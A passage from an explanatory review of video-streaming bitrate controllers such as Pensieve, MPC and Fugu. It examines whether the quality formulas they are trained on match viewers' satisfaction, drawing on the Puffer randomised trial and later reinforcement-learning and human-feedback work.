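A trained controller can disappoint viewers because the formula is a poor reward, because the simulator differed from the real network, or because training failed to find a policy that scores well. Viewers may make the same complaint in all three cases. Telling the causes apart requires computing the controller's score under the same formula in the simulator and on the real network, and comparing it with other controllers' scores in both places.

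| Cause | Score in the simulator | Score on the real network | Viewers' outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Higher than rivals | Higher than rivals | No better, or worse |
| Unrealistic simulator | Higher than rivals | Lower than rivals | Cannot test the reward |
| Weak optimiser | Lower than a known policy | Usually lower too | Cannot test the reward |

Only the top row is a case of Goodhart's law applied to the formula. In the other two, the controller did not score highly in the conditions that mattered, so we cannot tell from the poor results whether high scores please viewers. The margins of error also have to be small enough to show which controller really scored higher.

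Yan and colleagues provide an unusually clear example of training in an unrealistic environment. Their controller, Fugu, plans ahead using a neural network that predicts download times. They trained one version on data from Puffer and another in an emulator, which replays recorded network speeds. The emulator-trained version did far worse with real users than every other controller in the trial, including the Puffer-trained version. Both versions used the same formula and planning method, so neither can explain the difference between them.

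Pensieve's results on Puffer are harder to interpret, because low SSIM could come from its reward, its training in a simulator or both. Yan and colleagues judged picture quality by SSIM but could not adapt Pensieve to maximise it, so Pensieve still maximised bitrate.

A simulator can rank policies wrongly even when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy reward is guaranteed to exist, but the same conditions do not guarantee a comparable simulator. Choosing from a short list of finished controllers therefore does not protect against this error if the ranking comes from simulated tests.

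A flawed reward can also go unnoticed while the optimiser is weak. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks and found that the true reward fell for five of them as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases the drop was sudden and hard to predict from the results of smaller agents. A team that improves its training method therefore needs to check viewers' outcomes again, even if the previous controller passed. If the new controller scores higher on the real network but viewers are less satisfied, the formula is at fault.

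## What do controllers learn when trained on a formula?

A controller's poor performance is stronger evidence of a flaw in its formula if the controller maximised the score well. Researchers have built two main kinds of optimiser. Planners work out the best sequence of versions before every request, while learned policies are trained beforehand by trial and error in a simulator.

### Planning five chunks ahead

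MPC, Yin and colleagues' planner, repeats a short calculation before each request. Mao and colleagues built their own copy of it to compare with Pensieve:

1. Forecast the download speed as the harmonic mean of the last five speeds. This mean gives slow downloads more weight: four at 2 Mbps and one at 6 Mbps average 2.3 Mbps, not 2.8.
2. List every way of choosing versions for the next five chunks. With six versions, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ sequences.
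3. Work out the stalls each sequence would cause at the forecast speed, and add up its score.
4. Request the first chunk of the best sequence, then start again.

The computation took at most 27 milliseconds. MPC finds the best score exactly, but only for the next 20 seconds of video and only if the forecast is right. Mao and colleagues found that plain MPC could do worse than a simple rate-based controller, because it relied too much on the buffer to cover its forecast errors.

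The cautious variant, RobustMPC, lowers its forecast according to the largest error it made over the last five chunks. It came closest to matching Pensieve, but it could be too cautious. On an artificial connection that averaged about 4.5 Mbps and fluctuated a lot, its forecasts stayed near 2 Mbps, so it never reached the high bitrates even though its buffer kept growing.

Looking further ahead soon becomes impractical, since every extra chunk multiplies the number of sequences by six. *Comyco* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that a similar solver took 1.6 milliseconds for five chunks and 2.6 seconds for nine.

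### How Pensieve learns from its score

Pensieve makes no explicit forecast. Its neural network receives the speeds and download times of the last eight chunks, along with the buffer level and the other inputs. Under the linear formula, the reward for chunk $k$ is

$$r_k = R_k - 4.3\,T_k - |R_k - R_{k-1}|$$

with bitrates in Mbps. Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by a method called policy gradient:

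$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k, a_k)\, A_k, \qquad A_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_k, a_k)$ is the probability of choosing version $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $V$ is the total reward from a state onwards, as estimated by a second network, the critic. $\gamma$ is 0.99, so each chunk's reward counts 1% less than the one before. The advantage $A_k$ measures how much better the choice turned out than the critic's estimate. The update makes the choice more likely in similar states if $A_k$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

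Suppose the last chunk played at 1.85 Mbps, the critic predicts 20 more points, and the policy now picks 2.85 Mbps. Without a stall, the reward is $2.85 - 1 = 1.85$, the same as for staying at 1.85 Mbps. If the critic predicts 19 points from the next state, the advantage is $1.85 + 0.99 \times 19 - 20 = 0.66$, and the policy becomes more likely to move up. With a one-second stall and the same prediction for the next state, the advantage would be −3.64. The critic's estimate of later rewards, which is needed only in training, lets Pensieve learn moves that bring no immediate gain.

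Mao and colleagues also added a bonus for random choices and reduced it over time, so that the policy would try many options early in training. They ran sixteen copies of the agent in parallel, and training took about four hours.

Mao and colleagues took their network conditions from two public collections, American broadband measurements and recordings from phones on Norwegian buses and trains. They made 1,000 traces of 320 seconds from each, trained on a random 80% and tested on the rest. They kept only source recordings that averaged below 6 Mbps and never fell below 0.2 Mbps, so that the choice of bitrate would matter.

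The Norwegian half of the test may have been too easy. Mao and colleagues describe that collection as 30 minutes of measurements, from which they cut the 1,000 traces with a sliding window. If so, the windows overlap heavily, and a random split would put near-copies of the test traces in the training set. A second experiment eases this concern, because a version trained entirely on artificial traces still beat RobustMPC on the real ones. It scored between 1.6 and 10.8% below the version trained on real data.

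### Saving up for high definition

Pensieve's behaviour changes with the formula. The change is clearest under the high-definition formula, which gives 12 points to a chunk at 1,850 kbps but only 3 to a chunk at 1,200 kbps. Mao and colleagues show a session on a Norwegian mobile connection too slow to carry HD continuously. Pensieve fetched chunks at 300 kbps until it had a large buffer, then jumped straight to 1,850 kbps and held that level for nearly 80 seconds. RobustMPC, maximising the same formula, kept a medium-sized buffer and chose bitrates between those two levels.

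A simplified case shows why saving up scores so well. On a steady 1 Mbps connection, a four-second chunk at 300 kbps adds 2.8 seconds to the buffer, while one at 1,850 kbps uses up 3.4. Here are two possible sessions of 35 chunks, neither of which stalls after starting:

| Session | High-definition | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chunks at 300 kbps, then 15 at 1,850 | 189 | 32.2 | 25.5 |
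| 17 chunks at 750 kbps, then 18 at 1,200 | 87 | 33.9 | 40.1 |

The first session scores more than twice as high as the second under the high-definition formula. The second scores slightly higher under the linear formula and much higher under the logarithmic one. A good optimiser would therefore stream quite differently to the same viewer on the same connection, depending on which formula the designer picked.

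Mao and colleagues attribute RobustMPC's choices to its short horizon, since the benefit of saving up buffered video comes many chunks later. Its cautious forecasts probably also contributed, because underestimating the connection speed makes HD chunks look slower to fetch than they are.

The first session shows 80 seconds of 240-line video, followed by a minute in HD. A viewer who cares only about HD might accept that, and the formula is meant to describe such a person. But anyone who leaves within the first 80 seconds sees only the poor picture. No simulated viewer leaves early, so in training the controller always has time to make up for the poor start. Mao and colleagues present the session as an example of long-term planning, which it is, but they did not ask any viewers about it, so it gives little evidence of whether the plan was worthwhile.

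The rating studies don't settle this either. Most SQoE-IV raters preferred a picture that sometimes improved to one that stayed poor, but the choice here is between a picture that sometimes improves and one that stays middling.

### How much of the score is left to gain?

Mao and colleagues tested the controllers in a real browser player over an emulated network. Averaged over the test traces, Pensieve scored 12 to 25% higher than the best existing controller, depending on the formula and the network. Much of the gain came from a 10.6 to 32.8% reduction in stalling. Pensieve did not lead on every term of the formulas. With the high-definition formula, it earned the most points for picture quality, while with the other two it combined reasonably high bitrates with few stalls and few changes in bitrate.

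The Pensieve paper also reports the best score that a planner with perfect knowledge of future network speeds could have achieved. Pensieve came within 9.6 to 14.3% of that score. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no real controller can know the future. To estimate how much, the paper uses a simulated network in which each chunk's download time depends on the previous one in a known way, plus random noise, so the best possible policy without foresight can be calculated exactly. That policy scored about 9% less than the planner with foresight, and Pensieve came within 0.2% of the policy's score.

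If the 9.6 to 14.3% figure holds, even perfect foresight could raise the average score by only about a sixth. So if viewers on similar networks were much less satisfied with such a controller than they could be, better training on the same formula could not help much. Most of the shortfall would have to come from the formula, or from a simulator that misrepresents the network.

Mao and colleagues retrained Pensieve and adjusted both planners for each formula, then scored them by that formula. This compares the optimisers fairly, but it does not test whether the formula matches what viewers want. Pensieve could have won in the same way with a formula that favoured video that viewers hate. Their tests on live networks have the same limit, because they again scored the controllers with the linear formula. In those tests, a laptop loaded the video ten times with each controller over a mobile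 network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link from Shanghai to Boston.

Later work also shows that Pensieve was further from the ceiling than the 0.2% suggests. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) reports that Pensieve hardly ever picked 1,200 or 2,850 kbps. On a steady 3,000 kbps connection, fast enough for the 2,850 kbps version, it chose that version for only 0.4% of chunks and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps. A buffer-based controller, a rate-based one and RobustMPC all settled on 2,850 kbps.

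This habit lowers Pensieve's own score. Staying at 2,850 kbps earns 2.85 points per chunk under the linear formula. A repeating pattern of three chunks at 1,850 and two at 4,300 has almost the same average bitrate, but the smoothness penalty reduces its score to 1.85, no better than staying at 1,850 throughout. The formula therefore doesn't explain the habit. The paper attributes it to training, which reinforces whichever choices have earned good rewards. Once four of the six bitrates worked reasonably well, the policy kept using them and dropped the other two. Slightly redesigning the network to move the previous chunk's bitrate closer to the output raised the average score by 5.1%. Mao and colleagues thought the remaining gap left little room for improvement, but this gain is a sizeable share of it.

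Average scores can also hide poor results on particular networks. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, trained a program to search for plausible conditions in which a controller falls as far as possible behind a reference. In the cases it found, Pensieve and two learned controllers for other network tasks lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance. For Pensieve, the reference could include a planner that knew the coming bandwidth, so a real controller could not have avoided all of the loss. When bandwidth dropped, Pensieve typically erred by picking bitrates that neither the recent speeds nor the buffer could sustain. Simple rules that overrode it in risky states closed 85% of the gap with the reference.

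The 2017 ranking does not always hold. In *ReForge*'s tests with a real player and the same linear formula, RobustMPC averaged 2.31 points per chunk and Pensieve averaged 1.86 on three recordings from each of nine datasets.

### When the simulator is the problem

Pensieve's simulator assumes that a download gets the full speed listed in the trace, whichever bitrate the controller picks. Real connections often start slowly and speed up, so a small chunk may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. Mao and colleagues saw this on an emulated 6 Mbps link, where players fetching low-bitrate chunks measured lower speeds. The effect disappeared when they switched off a server setting that makes a connection start slowly again after a pause, and they recommend switching it off.

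The same effect distorts traces recorded from streaming sessions, because each trace partly reflects the choices of the controller that was running. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) built a simulator that estimates the underlying network state and corrects for those choices. They used it to retune a version of BOLA that had stalled more than a simpler buffer-based controller on Puffer, then tested the retuned version on real users. It stalled 0.7 times as much as the simpler controller. A standard simulator had predicted 1.34 times as much, so a team relying on it would have rejected the improvement. A controller trained in such a simulator can likewise learn to avoid good choices.

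### More bits do not always make a better picture

All three of Pensieve's formulas measure picture quality by bitrate, which works poorly when some chunks are harder to compress than others. Take an invented film in which a quiet conversation comes just before a chase, with these VMAF scores out of 100:

| Chunk | At 1,850 kbps | At 2,850 kbps |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 90 | 93 |
| Chase | 65 | 80 |

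If the connection has room to improve only one chunk, it should be the chase, but the linear formula adds one point for the extra megabit in either chunk. Its smoothness penalty makes this worse because it counts changes in bitrate rather than picture quality. Playing both chunks at 1,850 kbps incurs no penalty, although picture quality drops by 25 VMAF points at the chase. Raising the chase to 2,850 kbps reduces that drop to 10 points, but the formula subtracts one point for the increase in bitrate and another when the controller comes back down. The score therefore rewards a controller for avoiding bitrate changes that would keep picture quality steadier.

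Huang and colleagues designed Comyco to avoid this. Its neural network receives the VMAF score of every version of the next chunk, and its formula uses VMAF in place of bitrate. They compared a quality-aware controller with a bitrate-aware one on the same video. The bitrate-aware controller chose higher bitrates, but its picture quality fluctuated widely, and it often used up its buffer to get a barely better picture. The quality-aware controller had steadier picture quality and kept more video in its buffer.

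Viewers' ratings support the change to VMAF. In the SQoE-III database, VMAF's linear correlation with mean opinion scores was 16 to 44% higher than that of the other measures Huang and colleagues tried, which included bitrate and SSIM. They then fitted the weights of their formula to part of the same database. On the remaining sessions, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.63 for Pensieve's formula and 0.71 for MPC's. However, being fitted to this database gave their formula an advantage, and another linear formula reached 0.77 without VMAF.

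Comyco also learns differently. In training, a solver is given the upcoming network speeds and works out the best next choice by looking eight chunks ahead, and the neural network learns to copy that choice. The slow search happens only in training, so the finished controller decides quickly and doesn't need future network speeds. Comyco needed about 1,700 times fewer training samples than Pensieve and delivered 7.4% higher average VMAF for the same stall time. Huang and colleagues had retrained Pensieve with their own inputs and formula, so this gain probably comes more from the training method than from the switch to VMAF. It is a further sign that Pensieve's original training did not reach the highest score possible.

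When retrained this way, Pensieve beat RobustMPC by only 3.5%, compared with 10.5% under the linear formula. Huang and colleagues suggest that the new score is harder to raise because it reflects real opinions. They may be right, but the two scales have different zero points, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Has anyone caught a controller exploiting a formula?

Few cases have been published. The clearest is in *Tiyuntsong* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group at Tsinghua University. Huang and colleagues trained Pensieve with its default settings for about seven days instead of the original four hours. It learned a very simple policy of fetching the lowest bitrate until the buffer was large enough, then fetching the highest. Its score stayed high, which they describe as succeeding "via some tricks".

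The arithmetic makes this believable. On a steady 2 Mbps connection, playing 16 chunks at 300 kbps builds up enough buffer to play the next 11 at 4,300 kbps without a stall. The viewer gets more than a minute of 240p video, then 44 seconds of the sharpest picture available. Under the linear formula, this session scores 48.1 points, less than 4% below the 49.95 points for playing all 27 chunks at 1,850 kbps, which gives a steady 720p picture. Under the logarithmic formula, it would score only a little over half as much as the steady session.

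The steady session still scores higher in this example, but the formula gives the optimiser very little incentive to avoid the odd policy. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on the definition, and the evidence is thin. Huang and colleagues illustrate the policy with a single set of charts and did not ask viewers about it. They also did not track how it changed over the seven days, so we can't tell whether the longer training caused it. The policy closely resembles the saving-up session that Mao and colleagues had presented as a success a year earlier, under a different formula.

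Huang, Zhang and Sun (2020), in *Self-play Reinforcement Learning for Video Transmission*, compared the best possible policy under a linear (weighted-sum) formula with the best policy for a requirement stated in words, which put little stalling first and high bitrate second. The two policies differed both on a fixed 0.5 Mbps connection and on a recorded network. Even a policy that maximises a weighted sum perfectly can therefore violate the designer's stated priorities.

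Their remedy was to drop the score. The policy plays the same session several times, a rule picks the better of each pair, and training makes the winning choices more likely. But the rule is also a proxy that researchers wrote without asking viewers. If it always puts low stalling first, a session at the lowest bitrate throughout beats a far sharper one that stalls a little more. The paper recommends treating small differences as ties, which reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide which differences count as small.

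Alt and colleagues' controller may be another case of a formula rewarding behaviour that viewers dislike. It got the top score in its test despite heavy stalling, although its network was partly responsible for the stalling. In their 2023 paper on human feedback, Huang and colleagues also warn of "unexpected behaviors" from controllers optimised on models of average ratings. Pensieve's swings between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps look just as strange to a viewer, but they are a different kind of problem because they lower the score.

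The list may be short because exploitation is rare, at least when the stall penalty is reasonably heavy. It may also be short because few people have looked, since most papers report the score and the averages behind it. Judged by those averages, the worse of the two sessions at 2 Mbps would look better. It starts with a minute of 240-line video, but it has a higher average bitrate than the steady session (1.93 Mbps against 1.85), no stalls and only one change in quality.

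## What did a randomised trial with real viewers show?

Simulated sessions have no viewers, so they cannot show whether people would have minded any of these policies. Puffer, the Stanford television website, assigned controllers to real viewers at random and recorded how long they stayed with each. The final results of its main trial, which Yan and colleagues published in 2020, allow a rare check on whether a controller that scores higher on a quality formula also keeps people watching.

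### Five controllers on live television

Puffer is free and carries six American broadcast channels. Its server cuts each channel into chunks of about two seconds and encodes every chunk in ten versions, from roughly 200 kbps to 5,500 kbps. The player's buffer holds at most 15 seconds. The researchers recruited viewers with advertisements on Google and Reddit and paid some people to take part. Events such as the Super Bowl brought in many more viewers. Viewers did not know which controller they had.

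The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019. Its analysis covers 637,189 streams from 54,612 internet addresses, totalling 13.1 years of video. A stream is the viewing of one channel, and a visit can contain several. Yan and colleagues excluded streams that played for less than four seconds. Excluding data after random assignment can bias a trial if one controller drives more people away in those first seconds, but the share of streams excluded was 56 or 57% for every controller.

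| Controller | How it chooses | What it tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| BBA | The buffer level sets a limit on chunk size | SSIM of the next chunk |
| MPC | Plans ahead using the average of recent speeds | SSIM, minus stalls and changes in SSIM |
| RobustMPC | Plans ahead using a more cautious forecast | Same as MPC |
| Fugu | Plans ahead using a learned forecast | Same as MPC |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained in simulation | Bitrate, minus stalls and changes in bitrate |

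BBA is the simplest of the five. Huang, Johari and colleagues, in *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation*, had tested the idea on a commercial service with millions of users. Later papers mostly used it as a baseline to beat.

The three planners share one formula. For chunk $k$, with picture quality $Q_k$ and stall $T_k$ in seconds, it gives

$$Q_k - |Q_k - Q_{k-1}| - 100\,T_k$$

$Q_k$ is SSIM in decibels, $-10\log_{10}(1 - \text{SSIM})$, which spreads out the values close to a perfect picture. One second of stalling cancels the points gained by improving the picture by one decibel for 100 chunks, or 200 seconds of video. Yan and colleagues chose the weights to balance the conflicting goals and do not report fitting them to viewers' ratings or behaviour.

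### A controller that learns the network but not the choice

Fugu uses machine learning only to predict how long a chunk of a given size will take to download. A separate neural network makes this prediction for each of the next five chunks. Each network uses the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and the server's own measurements of the connection, such as delay and the amount of data in transit. The planner then picks the sequence of versions with the highest expected score.

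Fugu's network learns only to predict download times, and the player can check each prediction a few seconds later. A bad formula therefore cannot distort the forecasts, and Fugu's designers can change the stall weight without retraining anything. Pensieve's network learns what to choose under a particular formula, so changing the formula means training it again.

The forecast gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. Suppose the buffer holds three seconds of video, and a large version of the next chunk has an 80% chance of arriving in two seconds and a 20% chance of taking eight. A planner given only the most likely time predicts no stall. Given the probabilities, it predicts an average stall of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ second, which subtracts 100 points, far more than a sharper picture could add. When Yan and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single best guess, the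 stall ratio on Puffer was five times as high. That test covered only 39 days of video, but the difference is very large. Replacing the neural network with a linear model made the stall ratio 2.5 times as high.

Yan and colleagues retrained the predictor every day on the latest two weeks of data. To their disappointment, versions up to 11 months old did just as well.

### Which controller kept people watching?

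The first four columns of results below are the published averages. Yan and colleagues do not report a total score, so the last column shows an estimate of it based on those averages.

| Controller | Stall ratio | SSIM | SSIM variation | Time on site | Estimated score per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 33.6 min | 15.6 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 32.1 min | 15.1 |
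| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 31.6 min | 14.9 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 31.0 min | 14.8 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 30.8 min | 15.4 |

Fugu has the highest score and the longest viewing time, which is encouraging for the formula. But this result is a weak test of the formula's weights. Fugu also has the best picture, the steadiest quality and nearly the fewest stalls, so almost any sensible weights would rank it first.

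Among the other four controllers, viewing time does not follow the order of the formula's scores. MPC ranks second on the formula but last in viewing time. BBA, which does not plan, scores lower than MPC, but its viewers stayed on the site 1.3 minutes longer.

Across the five controllers, the estimated score has a rank correlation of 0.4 with time on site, and none of the formula's ingredients has a higher one. The correlation is 0 for low variation, 0.3 for low stalling and 0.4 for SSIM, which puts the controllers in the same order as the estimated score.

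Five controllers are too few to draw firm conclusions from these correlations. By the usual 5% standard, only a perfect match between two orders of five would be statistically significant. Time on site also has a margin of error of 0.8 or 0.9 minutes either way, while MPC and RobustMPC differ by only 0.2 minutes. If those two swapped places, the correlation would rise to 0.7 for SSIM and fall to −0.1 for low stalling. They were in the opposite order in the 2019 preprint.

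The gap between BBA and MPC is slightly larger than chance would usually produce for a single pair. But five controllers make ten pairs, and it would not be surprising for one of the ten to show a gap this large by chance.

MPC and RobustMPC maximise the same formula but made opposite compromises. MPC had the most stalling and nearly the best picture, while RobustMPC had the least stalling and the worst picture. People watched for almost the same time with each. If that means viewers found the two compromises equally good, the formula would need a stall weight of about 400, four times Puffer's, to score them equally. The data fit equally well if viewers hardly noticed either difference. The gap in stalling comes to about two seconds in a half-hour visit, and Yan (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, considers even the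 largest difference in SSIM unlikely to be visible in any single chunk.

RobustMPC also had the lowest estimated score on the formula it was designed to maximise, below BBA and Pensieve, which were designed to maximise something else. Its cautious forecasts probably explain this, since Fugu did much better with the same formula and planning method.

These results differed from those of earlier laboratory tests. When Yan and colleagues replayed recordings of American broadband connections in an emulator, Pensieve stalled the least and MPC had the best picture. With real viewers, Pensieve was in the middle for stalling and MPC stalled the most.

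### The extra minutes came after three hours

Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5 to 9% longer than those assigned to the other controllers. Yan and colleagues found that the whole difference came from visits of more than three hours, about 4% of all visits. Up to three hours, the share of viewers still on the site was nearly identical for all five controllers. The researchers say they do not understand why.

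If 4% of visits raise the overall average by 1.5 to 2.8 minutes, those visits must be roughly 40 to 70 minutes longer on average, which is a big change to attribute to picture quality. At the average stall ratios, three hours of viewing contains 14 seconds of stalling with Fugu and 24 seconds with MPC. Small annoyances might add up over an evening, but some of these viewers may have left the television on and walked away. The result depends on about 2,000 long visits per controller, so a fairly small number of unusual viewers could affect it.

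In the thesis, Yan suggests that time on site might depend on changes in quality, because RobustMPC had few stalls but short viewing times. Fugu's result fits that idea, since it had the steadiest picture, but MPC's picture was almost as steady and its viewers left soonest.

The 2019 preprint, based on 8.5 years of video, put the advantage at 10 to 20%, driven by visits of more than two and a half hours. The final analysis used more data, and its acknowledgements credit Emily Marx with finding and correcting bugs in the analysis tools. The effect may still be real, but its estimated size halved between the two versions and is clearly uncertain.

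### Why a year of video is not enough

Only 4% of the streams in the main trial had any stalls. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls, so a controller's stall ratio depends heavily on how many slow connections it happened to get. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the margin of error on each stall ratio was 13 to 21% of its value. Fugu's 0.13% and RobustMPC's 0.12% are therefore indistinguishable.

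Yan and colleagues calculate that a year of data per controller is not enough to reliably detect a 20% change in stalling. Earlier papers had reported total gains of 10 to 15% or 12 to 25%, based on recorded networks or on live tests lasting hours or days. Even a trial of a Pensieve-like controller on 30 million Facebook streams found no change in stalling larger than the noise.

Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years of video to detect a 15% difference between two finished controllers. Puffer had about 60 streams running at a time and collected that much in 12 days, so training a controller by trial and error on its live viewers would be extremely slow. Yan and colleagues understood YouTube to have more than 60 million streams running at a time, enough to collect two years of video in about a second, so large companies may be able to run experiments that a university cannot.

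### What held Pensieve back?

Pensieve had the second-highest average bitrate in the trial, after BBA, but only the fourth-best picture quality. It sent more data than Fugu and MPC, yet its picture quality was almost 0.4 decibels lower than theirs. This is to be expected from a reward for bitrate, which does not reward saving data on easy-to-compress chunks for use on harder ones.

BBA complicates the explanation, because it also delivered less quality per byte than the planners. It uses SSIM but considers only one chunk at a time, so it picks the best picture its limit allows even when the improvement is tiny. To deliver high quality per byte, a controller needs both a measure of picture quality and a plan for dividing data across several chunks. Comparing Pensieve with BBA is more informative, because BBA's bitrates were only slightly higher but its picture was 0.3 decibels better.

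The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Pensieve. The other four controllers had the SSIM of every version in advance and optimised for it, and the researchers used SSIM to judge the results. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that an SSIM-aware Pensieve might have done better. Pensieve ranked third for time on site, ahead of both MPC and RobustMPC, though within the margin of error. The trial shows that rewarding bitrate produces a worse picture by SSIM, but not that viewers minded the difference.

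The other possible cause was training in simulation, because the recordings Pensieve learned from had a noticeably different mix of speeds from Puffer's connections. In January 2020, Yan and colleagues tested a new version trained on recordings of Puffer sessions, using 3.8 years of video across four controllers. It did better than the original but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, so unfamiliar network speeds were not the main problem.

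Factors other than the reward could also explain Pensieve's result. The retrained version still learned in a simulator, with biases from the recorded network speeds. Most of the original Pensieve tests used a single video, whereas Puffer required a less tested version that could handle many. Training Pensieve twice, once on bitrate and once on SSIM, with everything else the same, would have isolated the effect of the reward.

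### A better picture measure can upset a controller

Replacing bitrate with SSIM is not always as simple as it sounds. Marx, Yan and Winstein (2020), in *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer*, describe what happened when they did this with the simplest form of BOLA. It gives each version $m$ of a chunk the value

$$\frac{V(v_m + \gamma p) - B}{S_m}$$

where $v_m$ is picture quality, $S_m$ is the size of the version, $B$ is the buffer level and $p$ is the chunk length. $V$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the designer sets in advance. The controller picks the version with the highest value, so it looks for the most quality per byte.

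Suppose the buffer is nearly empty and one version is twice as large as another but only 0.4 decibels better. On an easy chunk, $v_m + \gamma p$ might be 10 for the smaller version and 10.4 for the larger. Dividing by sizes of 1 and 2 gives 10 and 5.2, so the controller picks the smaller version, as it should. On a chunk that is hard to compress, the values might be 0.3 and 0.7, and dividing by size gives 0.3 and 0.35. The controller then picks the larger version, which doubles the download for a barely visible gain when a stall is most likely.

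This problem hardly arises when bitrate is the measure, because the quality values are about the same for every chunk. Marx and colleagues conclude that BOLA's fixed constants are fundamentally incompatible with a measure like SSIM. They tried two versions of BOLA, and both gave a better picture than BBA but stalled more.

Alomar and colleagues suspected that the constants were badly chosen. They used CausalSim to retune the first version, which had stalled 82% more than BBA in their data, until it stalled less than BBA. Poor tuning therefore seems to explain much of the trouble, even if fixed constants still cause odd choices on hard chunks. Such a controller can make SSIM look like a bad reward when the fault is in how the controller uses it.

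### Reinforcement learning catches up

Pensieve's results left open whether a policy trained entirely in simulation could beat simpler controllers on Puffer. *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that it could. The researchers trained a new neural network by reinforcement learning on recordings from Puffer, with a reward based on Fugu's formula. Two versions, Unagi and Maguro, ran on Puffer for a year from October 2022, in a comparison of controllers that covered 58.9 years of video. Unagi was trained on recordings picked at random. For Maguro, the researchers grouped recordings by speed and variability and picked more often from the rare groups, so that it trained more on difficult connections.

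Maguro stalled 78% less than Fugu and 81% less than BBA, and its picture quality was 0.12 decibels higher than Fugu's and 0.15 higher than BBA's. The differences in stalling are far outside the margins of error that were a problem in the 2019 trial. But Maguro's quality varied by 0.77 decibels, compared with 0.53 for Fugu. In the formula that both Maguro and Fugu used, this extra variation subtracts twice as many points as the sharper picture adds. Maguro might therefore not be the clear winner on that formula, because it scores higher only if Fugu stalled for more than about 0.08% of the time.

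To keep Maguro's training stable, Patel and colleagues also modified the rewards from that formula, compressing large ones with a square root and then capping them. Under the original formula, a ten-second stall subtracts ten times as many points as a one-second stall. After the square root, it subtracts only about 3.5 times as many, even before the cap.

The success is consistent with the suspicion that rewarding bitrate had hurt Pensieve's performance, but does not prove it, because Patel and colleagues also changed the network's design, inputs and training data. They followed Puffer's usual practice and judged the controllers by SSIM and stalling, not by how long people watched.

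### The same controllers in other countries

Puffer serves only viewers in the United States, from one server at Stanford. In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) argue that Puffer's results may not apply elsewhere. They also suspect survivorship bias, meaning that people with poor connections gave up on the site and the remaining viewers are easier to serve. As evidence, they cite Fugu's stall ratio, which fell by about half between February 2019 and February 2025 without any retraining. Faster home connections could also explain some of that fall.

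Random assignment keeps the comparison between controllers fair for the people who still visit, but those who most need a good controller may have stopped visiting.

Hoffman and colleagues built ABR-Arena, a test platform with servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch videos on it. The four algorithms ranked differently there than on Puffer. Maguro and Unagi both stalled more than 3.6 times as much as Fugu, and in São Paulo their stall ratios exceeded 3%. BBA, which had stalled the most on Puffer, matched Fugu on stalling but had a slightly worse picture.

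The reward cannot easily explain this reversal, because Maguro and Unagi had the same reward when they beat Fugu on Puffer. More likely, they had learned behaviour that suited Puffer's connections. Fugu had also learned from Puffer, but only to predict download times, and its planner still calculated the consequences of each choice each time.

ABR-Arena provides much less evidence than Puffer. It collected 510 hours of video, only 20 of them from the Mumbai server. Visits averaged under three minutes, so the start of each visit, when the buffer is still filling, affects the results much more than it would in an evening of television. Paying people to watch avoids the bias from viewers leaving the site, but it also removes the outcome that made Puffer's main trial valuable, because someone who is paid to watch has little reason to leave when the picture freezes.

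## Does a reward learned from viewers' ratings do better?

Engineers picked the weights in Puffer's formula and in most of the formulas before it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues instead trained a controller called Jade with a reward learned from viewers' ratings. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from work on language models. Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Jade follows the same steps with video sessions in place of answers.

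### Turning ratings into a reward

Jade's ratings come from SQoE-IV, whose raters never compared two sessions directly. Huang and colleagues therefore paired sessions that the same person had rated and recorded which got the higher score. As in their pairwise test of the formulas, neither how a person uses the scale nor how strongly they prefer one session affects the comparison.

The reward model gives each session a score $r$. If the viewer rated session $i$ above session $j$, the loss for that pair is

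$$-\log \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the first session scores 2 and the second scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the viewer preferred the first and 1.31 when the viewer preferred the second. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which raises the preferred session's score and lowers the other's. For ties, the loss also includes the squared difference between the two scores, which pulls them closer together.

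Huang and colleagues trained two reward models on about 5.8 million such pairs. The linear model is a weighted sum of VMAF, stall time, quality increases and quality decreases. The other is a small neural network that takes the VMAF, bitrate and stall time of the last seven chunks and outputs a number. It can represent patterns that a weighted sum cannot, such as a stall bothering viewers more when the picture was sharp.

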